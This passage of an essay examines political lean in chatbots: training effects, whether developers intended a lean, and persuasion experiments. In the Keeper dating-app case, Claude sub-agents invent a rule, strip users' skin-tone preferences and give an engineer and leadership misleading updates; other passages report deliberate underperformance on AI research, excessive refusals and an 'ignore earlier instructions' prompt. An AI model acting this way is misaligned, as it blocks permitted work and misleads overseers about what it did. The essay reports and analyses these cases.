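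The models quickly picked up the stance of their training examples. WildChat, which Olmo's makers also used, contains conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3 percent of the relevant ones were neutral. Training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Alpaca, a set of model-written examples, was mostly supportive of whatever the topic was. Training on it raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 15 points and barely changed its neutrality. Neither set had a political purpose. Alpaca may simply have made the model more agreeable, which would look left-wing on immigration and right-wing on gun rights.

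Preference tuning on two standard datasets had a much smaller effect, because the better and worse answers in each pair usually took the same position and differed in style or length. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it. On climate change, one method raised support by 27 points, another by 20, and a third by only 1.

They then wrote 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. With direct preference optimisation, the method Olmo's makers used, rewarding the supportive answers raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. Rewarding the opposing answers moved it only part of the way towards opposition, because this method works best on answers a model already tends to give. The classic method, which uses a separate reward model, changed its support by no more than 2 points, because a penalty for drifting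 from the starting point kept the model close to where it began.

Preference tuning can change a model's values if the paired responses it learns from differ in values. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) supports this with a test of Olmo 3.1, although it measured a preference for harmless options, not a political one. The test found no sign of this preference in the base model or after supervised fine-tuning, but a sharp rise after preference tuning. A sister model that went through the same stages never developed the preference. Its preference pairs compared good and bad reasoning, not good and bad behaviour towards users.

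### When the examples are unbalanced

Among Olmo's fine-tuning conversations that take a side, about 86 percent lean left. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how this kind of imbalance affects a model. They found 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers, and reworded some of them to create 11 training sets in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They then trained three base models on each set, using five combinations of fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

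Each model's score is D/(D + R), where D is the number of its answers that match the Democratic majority and R is the number that match the Republican majority. A model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers would reproduce that imbalance exactly if it scored 0.7, but the models' answers were more lopsided than their training examples. This happened with all three base models and all five combinations, and also when the researchers divided people by education or religion.

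Part of this effect could come from how a model picks its answer. If it gives the Democratic answer a probability of 70 percent and always writes its most probable answer, it will choose the Democratic answer every time. But Liu and colleagues also found amplification in the probabilities. It persisted when they mixed in unrelated training material, which matters because most of Olmo's examples aren't about politics. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the share in the training data.

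This is good evidence that training on a lopsided set of examples can make a model even more lopsided than the examples. We can't use it to estimate the size of the effect in Olmo, because multiple-choice survey answers teach political views much more directly than a slightly slanted conversation about housing does.

### Steering a model on purpose

Several researchers have deliberately used later training to give models a political lean, and they needed little material. Rozado trained RightWingGPT on only 6.8 million tokens; Olmo 3's pre-training mix is more than 800,000 times as large. He also made LeftWingGPT, which moved left on the political tests after training on 34,434 passages (7.6 million tokens) from publications such as *The New Yorker*, books by left-leaning writers, and answers that GPT-3.5 had written. Mowshowitz puts the total cost of the two models at about $2,000.

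Rozado also trained a moderate version, DepolarizingGPT, on 14,293 longer passages that try to combine ideas from both sides. It scored nearer the centre, so the same technique can reduce a lean as well as create one.

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, used preference tuning. They collected posts from Truth Social, a network popular with conservatives, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit, and had a large Llama model discard the poor ones. The model then wrote a question for each remaining post, with one answer that fitted the chosen ideology and one that did not. In a right-wing pair about finding trustworthy sources, the preferred answer named the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one named *The New York Times* and the BBC. The researchers used these pairs to tune two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, toward the chosen ideology,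 adjusting only a small fraction of their weights.

A reviewer would immediately notice the politics in those pairs, but subtler material can also shift a model's politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics questions with answers that leaned left or right but were factually defensible and passed a moderation check. The model then shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. It sometimes went much further than its training examples, endorsing political violence or a connection between race and IQ. Its score on a mathematics test changed by no more than one percentage point, so an ordinary check of its abilities would not have revealed the shift.

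### How far trained values carry over

Graham and colleagues' result suggests that a model can learn an outlook from answers on one subject. The model may have learned from its pre-training text that people who favour tax cuts also tend to favour longer prison sentences, so that training it on the first opinion also teaches it the second. If so, pre-training teaches the model which opinions go together, and fine-tuning determines which side it takes.

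Training on subjects less obviously linked to politics can also change a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one version of a Qwen model to support coastal teams and another to support southern ones. Both answered political questions differently from the original, and some of the differences were large. The study used only nine questions and found no clear reason for the particular changes, so it is more useful as a warning about side effects than as a guide to steering a model's politics.

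Liu and colleagues found that their models moved towards the favoured party even on political questions that the training examples had not covered, though less than on the covered ones. Making the examples more one-sided than about 70 to 30 had little further effect.

They also found that a model can pass on its political lean without discussing politics. They took models they had trained towards one side and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, one of them in school mathematics. Smaller models trained on those answers leaned towards the same side on the political survey. This makes Rozado's suspicion that ChatGPT's lean spread to other companies' models more plausible, because a developer could remove every political answer from another model's output and still import some of the lean by training on the rest. However, they had deliberately trained the original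 models to have strong preferences, and a mild lean might leave no measurable trace.

Research on other values shows that the kind of training example matters. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The study did not test partisan values, so it doesn't show that training a chatbot on fairness in general would make its answers on abortion or taxes more balanced.

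### Training a lean away

Liu and colleagues found that whether balanced examples remove a lean depends on the training method. Their Llama models started with scores from 0, always matching Republicans, to 0.99, nearly always matching Democrats. Further supervised fine-tuning on roughly equal numbers of Democratic and Republican answers brought every model back to about 0.5. Preference tuning on balanced pairs left the models close to where they started, and correcting an extreme lean took a clear majority of pairs favoring the other side. Some combinations of methods that included reinforcement learning couldn't restore balance with any mixture of examples.

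Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers, which an audit that measures only the lean would miss. When prompted to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer, models that had started out balanced and later came to favour Democrats switched on 39 percent of the relevant questions, while those that had favoured Democrats from the first stage switched on 14 percent.

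*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on unequal treatment of the two sides than on a model's opinions. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity when asked, but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a more qualified critique. Either reply might be acceptable by itself, and the slant appears only when someone compares them.

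The researchers used about 500 training prompts for each of two aims. For balanced framing, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. It then scored the trained model's answers from 1 to 5 by where they fell between those two, and answers in the middle earned the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a perfectly balanced answer with no content earned nothing. On the other prompts, the model earned rewards for doing what the user asked. Both aims were needed because a model trained only for balance could succeed by hedging everything, while one trained only to follow requests could succeed by enthusiastically taking whichever side the user requested.

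They applied this to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and tested it on matched topics such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. GPT-5.5 did the grading.

| Model | Balanced framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
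| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The trained model did better than every commercial model in the comparison on both measures, but unlike them, it had trained on a closely related task, with judges that used the same list of 38 slanting techniques as the final test. Phan and colleagues' "Helpfulness Consistency" measure can also miss unequal treatment. The judge scores each reply separately and the researchers average the scores, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get 50 percent, the same as one that half-helped both.

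Anthropic's even-handedness test uses quite different prompts, so it is better evidence. The trained model's score on it rose from 82 to 98 percent. The model's own policy preferences also moved towards the centre, although the researchers had not trained it for that. A system prompt was less effective. When the researchers used Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness as a system prompt for Claude models, the framing became more balanced but the answers became less helpful, and the combined score hardly changed.

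The method treats the midpoint between two sample answers written by Gemini as balanced. If the left-wing answer were mild and the right-wing one harsh, the midpoint would be right of centre, and the training would push the model there. Phan and colleagues checked samples from several models before choosing Gemini's, but they did not test samples written by people. Their topics come from American and other Western politics. Each test is a single question and answer, so the tests could miss a model that treats users differently many messages after they mention their politics.

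## Did developers intend the lean?

Researchers who steer a model on purpose say what they wanted. Rozado, for example, trained RightWingGPT on conservative writing because he wanted it to lean right. Commercial developers keep most of their training instructions private, so people judge their intentions from indirect evidence, such as workshop videos and the politics of their staff.

Developers may have planned a lean, meaning that someone with authority wanted the model to favour one side and acted on that wish. They may have noticed a lean and released the model anyway, or nobody at the company may have noticed it. Each possibility would leave different evidence.

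| The lean was | Evidence for this | Evidence against this |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Instructions, written before the training, that tell staff or raters to favour one side | Instructions that ask for balance, and signs that staff followed them |
| Noticed and tolerated | Test results or complaints that reached managers before they approved the release | Serious attempts to reduce the lean, even failed ones |
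| Unnoticed | No tests for a lean, and surprise when outsiders report one | Earlier complaints about the same behaviour |

Whether a developer intends a lean can change over time. Hardly any large developer can still claim ignorance of the lean, because conservatives were sharing screenshots by early 2023 and Meta acknowledged in April 2025 that all leading models had leaned left. A lean that began as an oversight may have lasted because the developer had other priorities.

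Brookings says that chatbots have leaned liberal, "sometimes deliberately so", but the deliberate efforts it describes are Musk's changes to Grok and Gab's conservative chatbot Arya. It names no company that set out to make a mainstream chatbot liberal. Molloy has a point in singling out Musk, because he announced his plans publicly. Critics of the other companies have no evidence of intent that direct, though Google came close to providing it.

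### The Gemini images

In February 2024, people asked Google's Gemini for pictures of Nazi soldiers, the American founders and US senators from the 1800s, and got racially diverse groups that could not have existed. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at the company, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users all over the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog. Google had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said Google had intended neither result.

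Raghavan had an obvious interest in calling the pictures a mistake, but they support his account, because a company trying to promote racial diversity is unlikely to have wanted pictures of Black Nazis. Still, his explanation confirms part of the accusation. Google did intend its pictures to show more diversity than the model would have shown by itself, and many conservatives consider that a political aim. Google failed to notice what this correction did to pictures of the past, apparently because its testers had been checking whether pictures of ordinary people were too white.

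This is the best-documented case of a mainstream developer building into a product a value that conservatives reject. It is weak evidence about how a model answers questions on taxes or the death penalty, because a rule about pictures need not affect those answers. Google's models were among the least slanted in later tests on policy questions, possibly because the embarrassment made the company more careful.

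### The Partnership on AI workshops

The accusation that companies worked together to make their models lean is based largely on videos that the American Accountability Foundation, a conservative research group, released in July 2023. The videos showed workshops at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. The foundation wrote that the partnership "explicitly cites Karl Marx and Critical Race Theory in their plans".

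Marx came up in a 2021 workshop on "data colonialism", the idea that companies take people's data much as empires took land. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Nick Couldry, a media professor at the London School of Economics, suggested adapting Marx's account of labour relations to "data relations". TheBlaze reports that Couldry later said economists of all political persuasions find Marx useful for understanding capitalism, and that AI is part of capitalism. He seems to have been discussing how technology companies make money, not what a chatbot should tell its users. His theory is mainly a criticism of companies like the ones that founded the partnership, so it would be odd for them to base a secret plan on it.

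The other workshop was closer to how companies build AI. It concerned algorithmic fairness, which means checking whether automated decisions, such as those on loans or job applications, treat groups of people equally. Such a check requires data on people's race, and the workshop drew on a paper that examined how researchers define racial categories. The paper used critical race theory, which treats racism as part of laws and institutions as well as individual attitudes. Remi Denton, a Google scientist, said race is central because algorithms distribute both resources and "representation". A chatbot's answers also represent groups of people, so the discussion could have influenced how someone at Google thought about those answers.

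A workshop could make a model lean only if a company adopted its ideas, put them into rating instructions or training examples, and then trained the model on them. The videos show people talking, but they don't show a company taking any of these steps. The Daily Caller News Foundation also reports that the partnership openly tries to influence companies through tools and recommendations, and that the partnership's former chief of staff, Steven Adler, had gone to work on safety and governance at OpenAI. These facts are evidence of an opportunity to influence a model, but they don't establish that anyone used it.

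The news service also tested ChatGPT and found that it would write a joke about Jesus but not about Muhammad. That is a double standard, but OpenAI could have had a commercial reason for it, such as fear of a scandal.

The American Accountability Foundation also objected to a Microsoft paper on responsible AI. The paper argued that bias can arise simply because researchers are typically male, often white and usually well off, and it recommended hiring a more diverse staff. Larry Ward similarly blames AI's slant on the people who built it, and he differs from Microsoft mainly over which outlook is overrepresented.

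### Subpoenas

Congress can demand private records that outsiders don't have. In March 2025, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed sixteen technology companies, according to the Roko's Basilisk newsletter *Is Your AI Secretly Red or Blue?* He asked whether the federal government had pressed them to use AI for censorship and told them to preserve their communications with the Biden administration.

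These questions were too narrow to settle whether developers intended a lean. If employees had slanted a model without encouragement from any official, their company could comply fully without handing over anything that revealed it. A letter from an official would show pressure, but not that the company gave in. Companies' instructions to their raters and the results of any political tests they ran before release would be much more useful.

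The Biden administration exerted some of its influence publicly, by issuing principles for protecting people from algorithmic discrimination and requiring civil rights oversight of AI in hiring, housing and policing. Those measures mostly concerned automated decisions about people, so a company could comply with them even if its chatbot favoured conservative policies such as tax cuts.

No one seems to have publicly cited internal company documents as evidence that AI developers intended the lean. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened an investigation into whether Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had trained their systems to give biased answers about Trump.

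Vance expects government pressure to return. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, on a site that compares news coverage, reports his prediction that the next Democratic president will preside over the country's worst censorship problem ever unless Congress passes free speech protections for AI. This accusation differs from the one about secular, progressive developers, because if officials had to pressure companies into a lean, the companies presumably would not have chosen it.

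### Staff and their bosses

The claim about progressive staff has better evidence. Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling of Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies studied the politics of American tech employees and found that they sympathised with the left more strongly than employees in any other industry. In 2020, for instance, they gave disproportionate support to Bernie Sanders, a senator who calls himself a democratic socialist. They were also unusually hostile to the political establishment. Selling gave ChatGPT's sensitivity to racism and sexism as an example of how employees' values shape products.

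But the study was about employees' politics, so Selling's comment on ChatGPT is an interpretation and not a finding. The tech industry also includes people who sell advertising or maintain payroll software. Only a small number of employees write model specifications or rating instructions, and they may be further left or right than the industry as a whole.

GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. Bernie Sanders has campaigned for both, but a model could pick up a similar position from the web even if no one at OpenAI shared his views. Documents in the Pile, one of the text collections that Ceron and colleagues examined, supported a larger welfare state about twice as often as they opposed it.

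The gap between these employees and their more conservative bosses complicates Vance's argument, which seemed to blame founders and chief executives, though a boss could be well to the right of the staff and still vote for Democrats. If bosses and staff disagree, it is unclear what it means to say the company intended the lean, because an engineer could deliberately choose slanted examples while the chief executive wanted neutral ones. The closest documented case is at xAI, which blamed one employee for the line in Grok's prompt that protected Musk and Trump from criticism.

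Most influence from staff would probably be less deliberate than that. A rater who prefers the answer that mentions low-wage workers first may sincerely think it is better. Records of instructions would not reveal this slant, because nobody gave an instruction. A company could look for it by having Democratic and Republican employees rate the same answers and comparing their choices.

### The home security system

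Vance's only example at Samford was the story that Claude had stopped a home security system from reporting an intruder's race or gender. He told it in one sentence, which webindia123 quotes, and did not name the homeowner or give a date. Semblen, which collected 29 articles and posts about the speech, notes that news outlets repeated the story "without further detail". That leaves Vance as the only source, and nobody can check his account without the homeowner's instructions and Claude's changes. Anthropic does not appear to have responded to the story.

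A similar and much better documented complaint appeared four days before the speech. Jake Kozloski runs Keeper, a dating service that uses AI to match people. On November 27, 2026, he accused Claude of secretly removing users' skin-tone preferences from the company's software and of sabotaging a separate model that estimated IQ. Faisal (2026), in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*, sets out the timeline that Kozloski assembled from logs and messages:

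- On October 15, an engineer told Claude to test how the system handled every stated preference about looks, including skin tone.
- On October 20, the head of machine learning asked for both members' ethnicities to be included in the attraction model, and Claude agreed.
- About an hour later, a sub-agent (a copy of the model working on part of the task) labelled ethnicity a protected trait and blocked its use unless the leadership approved. Another sub-agent then extended the rule to skin tone.
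- On October 22, Claude left the skin-tone restriction out of a shortened update to the leadership. It also told an engineer that the preferences should stay, while another sub-agent was removing them.

By Keeper's count, the system dropped the appearance preferences of about 6.5 percent of the members who had written any. In one test, it dropped a member's preferences for light skin and blue eyes. Kozloski called this "silently imposing your ideology on paying customers' products".

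Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus wrote that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). He said some of the users' complaints looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it makes for itself during long tasks.

Kozloski's own timeline fits this explanation fairly well. Claude first agreed to use ethnicity, and the restriction appeared only when a sub-agent planned the work. If Anthropic had trained Claude to reject such requests, it would probably have objected at the start. But overcaution doesn't explain why the rule was specifically about race. Claude probably learned somewhere in its training that software should treat race as a protected trait, perhaps from documents about discrimination law or from examples that Anthropic chose. So Anthropic could be right that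 it never planned the behaviour, and Kozloski could also be right that the model imposed a value on his product. The misleading updates are a serious fault whether or not Anthropic planned the behaviour.

In a different episode, Anthropic left written evidence of its plan. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its published documentation said that some safeguards, invisible to the user, would make the model's help less effective for certain kinds of AI research. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The safeguards had nothing to do with partisan politics, but they show that a developer can deliberately make a model work against some users without telling them at the time.

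Arbus also said that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Faisal reports that in an outside test of 189 coding sessions, Claude did worse when told that its work would train a model without human review. He adds that none of this proves intent in Keeper's case.

If Vance's story is accurate, it could have the same explanation as Keeper's. A model asked to improve a security system might decide that software shouldn't classify people by race, even though a description of an intruder would normally include race. Vance would need an instruction or a set of training examples to show that Anthropic wanted this.

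### What developers say they train for

Model specifications are the closest thing to such instructions that the public can read. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to have no agenda of their own and to describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly. It also told them to generally take no stance on moral questions, but to say plainly that slavery was wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

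The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people with opposing politics. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. It says that Claude should not, by default, volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues, and that Claude should be able to argue for a position it doesn't hold in terms that the position's supporters would accept. Anthropic also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

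Neither company asks for a partisan lean, but both leave room for one, because someone has to decide which moral questions are as settled as slavery and when the evidence is clear. OpenAI's "harm minimisation" and "care" also resemble the values that Hagendorff says liberals stress most. But OpenAI treats faithfulness to the user's intent as the foundation, and a faithful model would write a conservative column for a conservative. Anthropic's list of values for Claude to weigh includes both legitimate authority and the protection of vulnerable groups, so Hagendorff's complaint that developers ignore authority does not fit Anthropic well.

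Critics can find more support in an earlier document, Anthropic's first constitution, published in 2023. Some of its principles were borrowed from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Another was to prefer answers that people from non-Western cultures would be less likely to find offensive. Anthropic presumably wanted a model suitable for users all over the world, but a rater who applied these principles could easily end up favouring the left on immigration or religion. As with Google's pictures, any partisan effect may have been an accidental result of a deliberate choice.

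A company could publish a balanced specification and then ignore it. Its models' behaviour is some evidence of whether it did. In the replication of *The Washington Post*'s test, Claude Opus 4.8 usually took no side on the fairer questions, while GPT-5.5 usually favoured the left at least somewhat. Claude's answers therefore came much closer to its developer's stated aims than GPT-5.5's did to OpenAI's, which were similar. OpenAI may have tried less hard, or its training may have worked less well, but the scores don't show which.

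Changes between versions are more informative. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered political quiz questions, though it always added context about the debate. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused far more often. When it did answer, it sometimes said it had chosen arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. Anthropic evidently changed something, and the change matched what it later published. A model that refuses to state a preference may still lean one way, but a company that secretly wanted to spread progressive opinions would have little reason to make its model withhold them.

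A secret plan would also need a second set of instructions that contradicted the public one. When thousands of contractors rated answers, many people would have seen those instructions, and somebody might have leaked them. Today another model can do much of the rating, following a prompt that only a few employees have read, so the lack of a leak is weaker evidence against such a plan than it was in 2023.

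### Why similar models do not prove a plan

Chatbots from rival companies mostly lean the same way. This could happen without coordination, because companies would probably get similar results if they collected the same web pages, hired people with similar politics or trained their models to avoid the same harms.

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little the similarity proves. The odds that the companies had a shared plan, after seeing similar models, equal the earlier odds multiplied by

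P(similar models | shared plan) / P(similar models | no shared plan).

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that developers had a shared plan, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that similar models would be 95 percent likely with a plan, and that common data, staff and aims would make them 90 percent likely without one. Seeing similar models then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability of a plan from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. These figures are invented, but similarity will barely change the probability whenever other explanations make it almost as likely as a plan would.

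The innocent explanations are also hard to tell apart because they predict similar models, so unusual cases are more useful. DeepSeek's staff are mostly in China, yet its V4 Pro usually gave only left-leaning arguments in the *Post*'s test. A model can therefore lean left on American issues without an American staff. This favours the explanation based on web text, although DeepSeek may also have trained the model on ChatGPT's answers, which could have passed on the preferences of OpenAI's raters.

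Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, uses technology from Perplexity, an AI search company, and cites only a handful of outlets, all conservative. Brookings still found that it scored as liberal on the Political Compass and as "outsider left" on the Pew quiz. The people who chose its sources presumably didn't want that result. They had changed what the chatbot cited but, as far as Brookings could tell, had done little to the underlying model.

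We can learn more about companies' choices from how their models differ than from what they have in common. Google and OpenAI use much of the same public web and recruit from the same pool of engineers. Yet under the *Post*'s instructions, Gemini nearly always presented both sides, while GPT-5.5 usually gave only the left's arguments. Common causes may explain why models lean left, but a company doesn't have to accept a lean as large as GPT-5.5's. OpenAI has known about the problem for years and says it has reduced it, so it has probably noticed the remaining lean and partly tolerated it. Its reasons may not be political, because improving coding or cutting costs brings in more business than balancing answers about the death penalty.

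## Do slanted chatbots change their users' views?

Potter, Lai and colleagues (*Hidden Persuaders*, 2024) ran an early test in 2024, while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were still the expected presidential nominees. They had 695 registered American voters discuss the two men's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 for five exchanges, without instructing the models to persuade anyone. Another 240 voters wrote down their thoughts on political questions instead. Everyone divided 100 points between the candidates before and after. Among those who used a chatbot, Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with only writing, talking to a chatbot added 1.5 to 2.3 points to Biden's score, depending on the model.

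The better-known result is that Biden's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. It sounds much larger because the researchers counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. About 24 percent of the undecided participants moved to Biden. Trump supporters moved a little on average, though some hardened their views.

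Other experiments have used chatbots told to persuade, chatbots with a slant hidden in their instructions, and ordinary chatbots with whatever lean their training gave them. Complaints like Filingeri's are about ordinary chatbots, so the experiments that added instructions mainly show what a company could do with its model.

### Chatbots with orders to persuade

In *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans, using messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants gave their opinion of a policy, such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons, then read a short message and gave their opinion again. The AI messages changed opinions more than the unrelated text that a comparison group read. They were also about as persuasive as messages written by people, according to Robb Willer, one of the researchers,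 quoted in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025).

In a later experiment, published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Trump or Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the conservative think tank AEI, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports a larger shift among Harris voters, at almost four points, than among Trump voters, at 2.3. The chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points.

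*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that chatbots had sizeable effects on people's political behaviour as well as their attitudes.

### A slant hidden in the instructions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal instructions, hidden conservative instructions or none. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover city money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and the chatbot commented on their plan. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

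The participants also asked about subjects that few of them knew, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Their opinions often moved towards the chatbot's view, even when the other party held that view. On two subjects that liberals usually favour, the neutral version moved people in both parties to the left. The model's ordinary lean could explain this. But no group researched these subjects without a chatbot, so it may instead be that people tend to like a policy, such as an old wildlife law, once they learn what it does.

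In both tasks, people had to discuss the subject on which the chatbot was slanted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a slanted chatbot without that requirement in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups had the unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

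Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month changed by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by about 1 point after the hidden persuasion, a change the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service to create more openings. This rarity explains only part of why hidden persuasion had a smaller effect than the open conversation. The secret instructions raised the share of users who saw the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect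 of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on each user reached, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

This is the best evidence that an owner can't easily change opinions on a chosen issue by quietly editing a system prompt. It is weaker evidence about a general lean, because a chatbot that tilts its answers on taxes, crime, schools and immigration would have many more chances to influence users than one that promotes a single cause. Velez and colleagues reply that outsiders could detect such a broad slant more easily. They also acknowledge that a company could train a model to be more persuasive, which they did not try.

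### Ordinary chatbots

The most direct test of an ordinary lean found no effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used survey questions to find the models furthest to the left and right on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. They then showed 1,523 Americans one proposal on each subject. Some participants chatted with a model for three minutes before supporting or opposing the proposal, and others answered without a chat. When the models only discussed the proposal, they did not move people towards their measured side (the effect was −0.2 percentage points). Instructing the models to argue for that side added 10.6 points.

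The study could have missed a small effect. Judging by how it converts odds into percentage points, its margin of error allows an effect of up to about 1.5 points. Users may also never have encountered the lean. Only half of the ordinary conversations ended on the side that the model's survey answers predicted, which is no better than chance, perhaps because models tend to be more balanced in open answers than on questionnaires.

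The result may also be compatible with the earlier one on Biden and Trump. A 100-point scale can register shifts too small to change a yes-or-no answer, and the models in the earlier study were more openly one-sided. In a separate test of 18 models from that period, Potter and colleagues found that the models refused 36 percent of requests to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies, compared with 17 percent for Trump's.

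People change their minds after talking with ordinary chatbots, though not necessarily toward any political lean the chatbot has. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. Of those who discussed American political issues, 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale, counting shifts in either direction.

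The six models' effects did not differ significantly overall. That counts against the idea that a user's politics depend on which company's chatbot they pick, but a comparison among models can't detect a lean that all of them share. Hewitt and colleagues also compared the chatbots with earlier events where randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, questioned experts and debated the same proposals. The chatbots tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as those events had. So some of the chatbots' influence may come from information that would persuade people anyway, although the events' organisers also had to choose what counted as balanced.

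In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 adults just after Britain's 2024 general election. They estimated that as many as 13 percent of eligible voters, and 32 percent of chatbot users, had asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. In an experiment, 1,147 other people used either a chatbot or a search engine to research subjects such as immigration and climate change. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount.

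Both groups also moved slightly towards progressive opinions, again by almost the same amount. Someone who studied only the chatbot users might have blamed the chatbot for this shift. Filingeri could answer that search engines are biased too. The experiment can't rule that out, but it does suggest that switching from one tool to the other made little difference. In a further trial with 1,711 people, GPT-4o had no greater effect on beliefs when told to persuade or agree with users, possibly because participants were looking up facts rather than debating.

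American results on learning are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that people who asked ChatGPT about crime rates or vaccine safety learned about as much as those who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures. These voters answered detailed questions better and were less overconfident than voters with an ordinary digital guide.

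### Noticing the slant and choosing a chatbot

In the mayor experiment, about 54 percent of the people who talked with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and the chatbot influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. That comparison is weak, because the groups were small and people who notice a slant may differ in other ways from people who don't.

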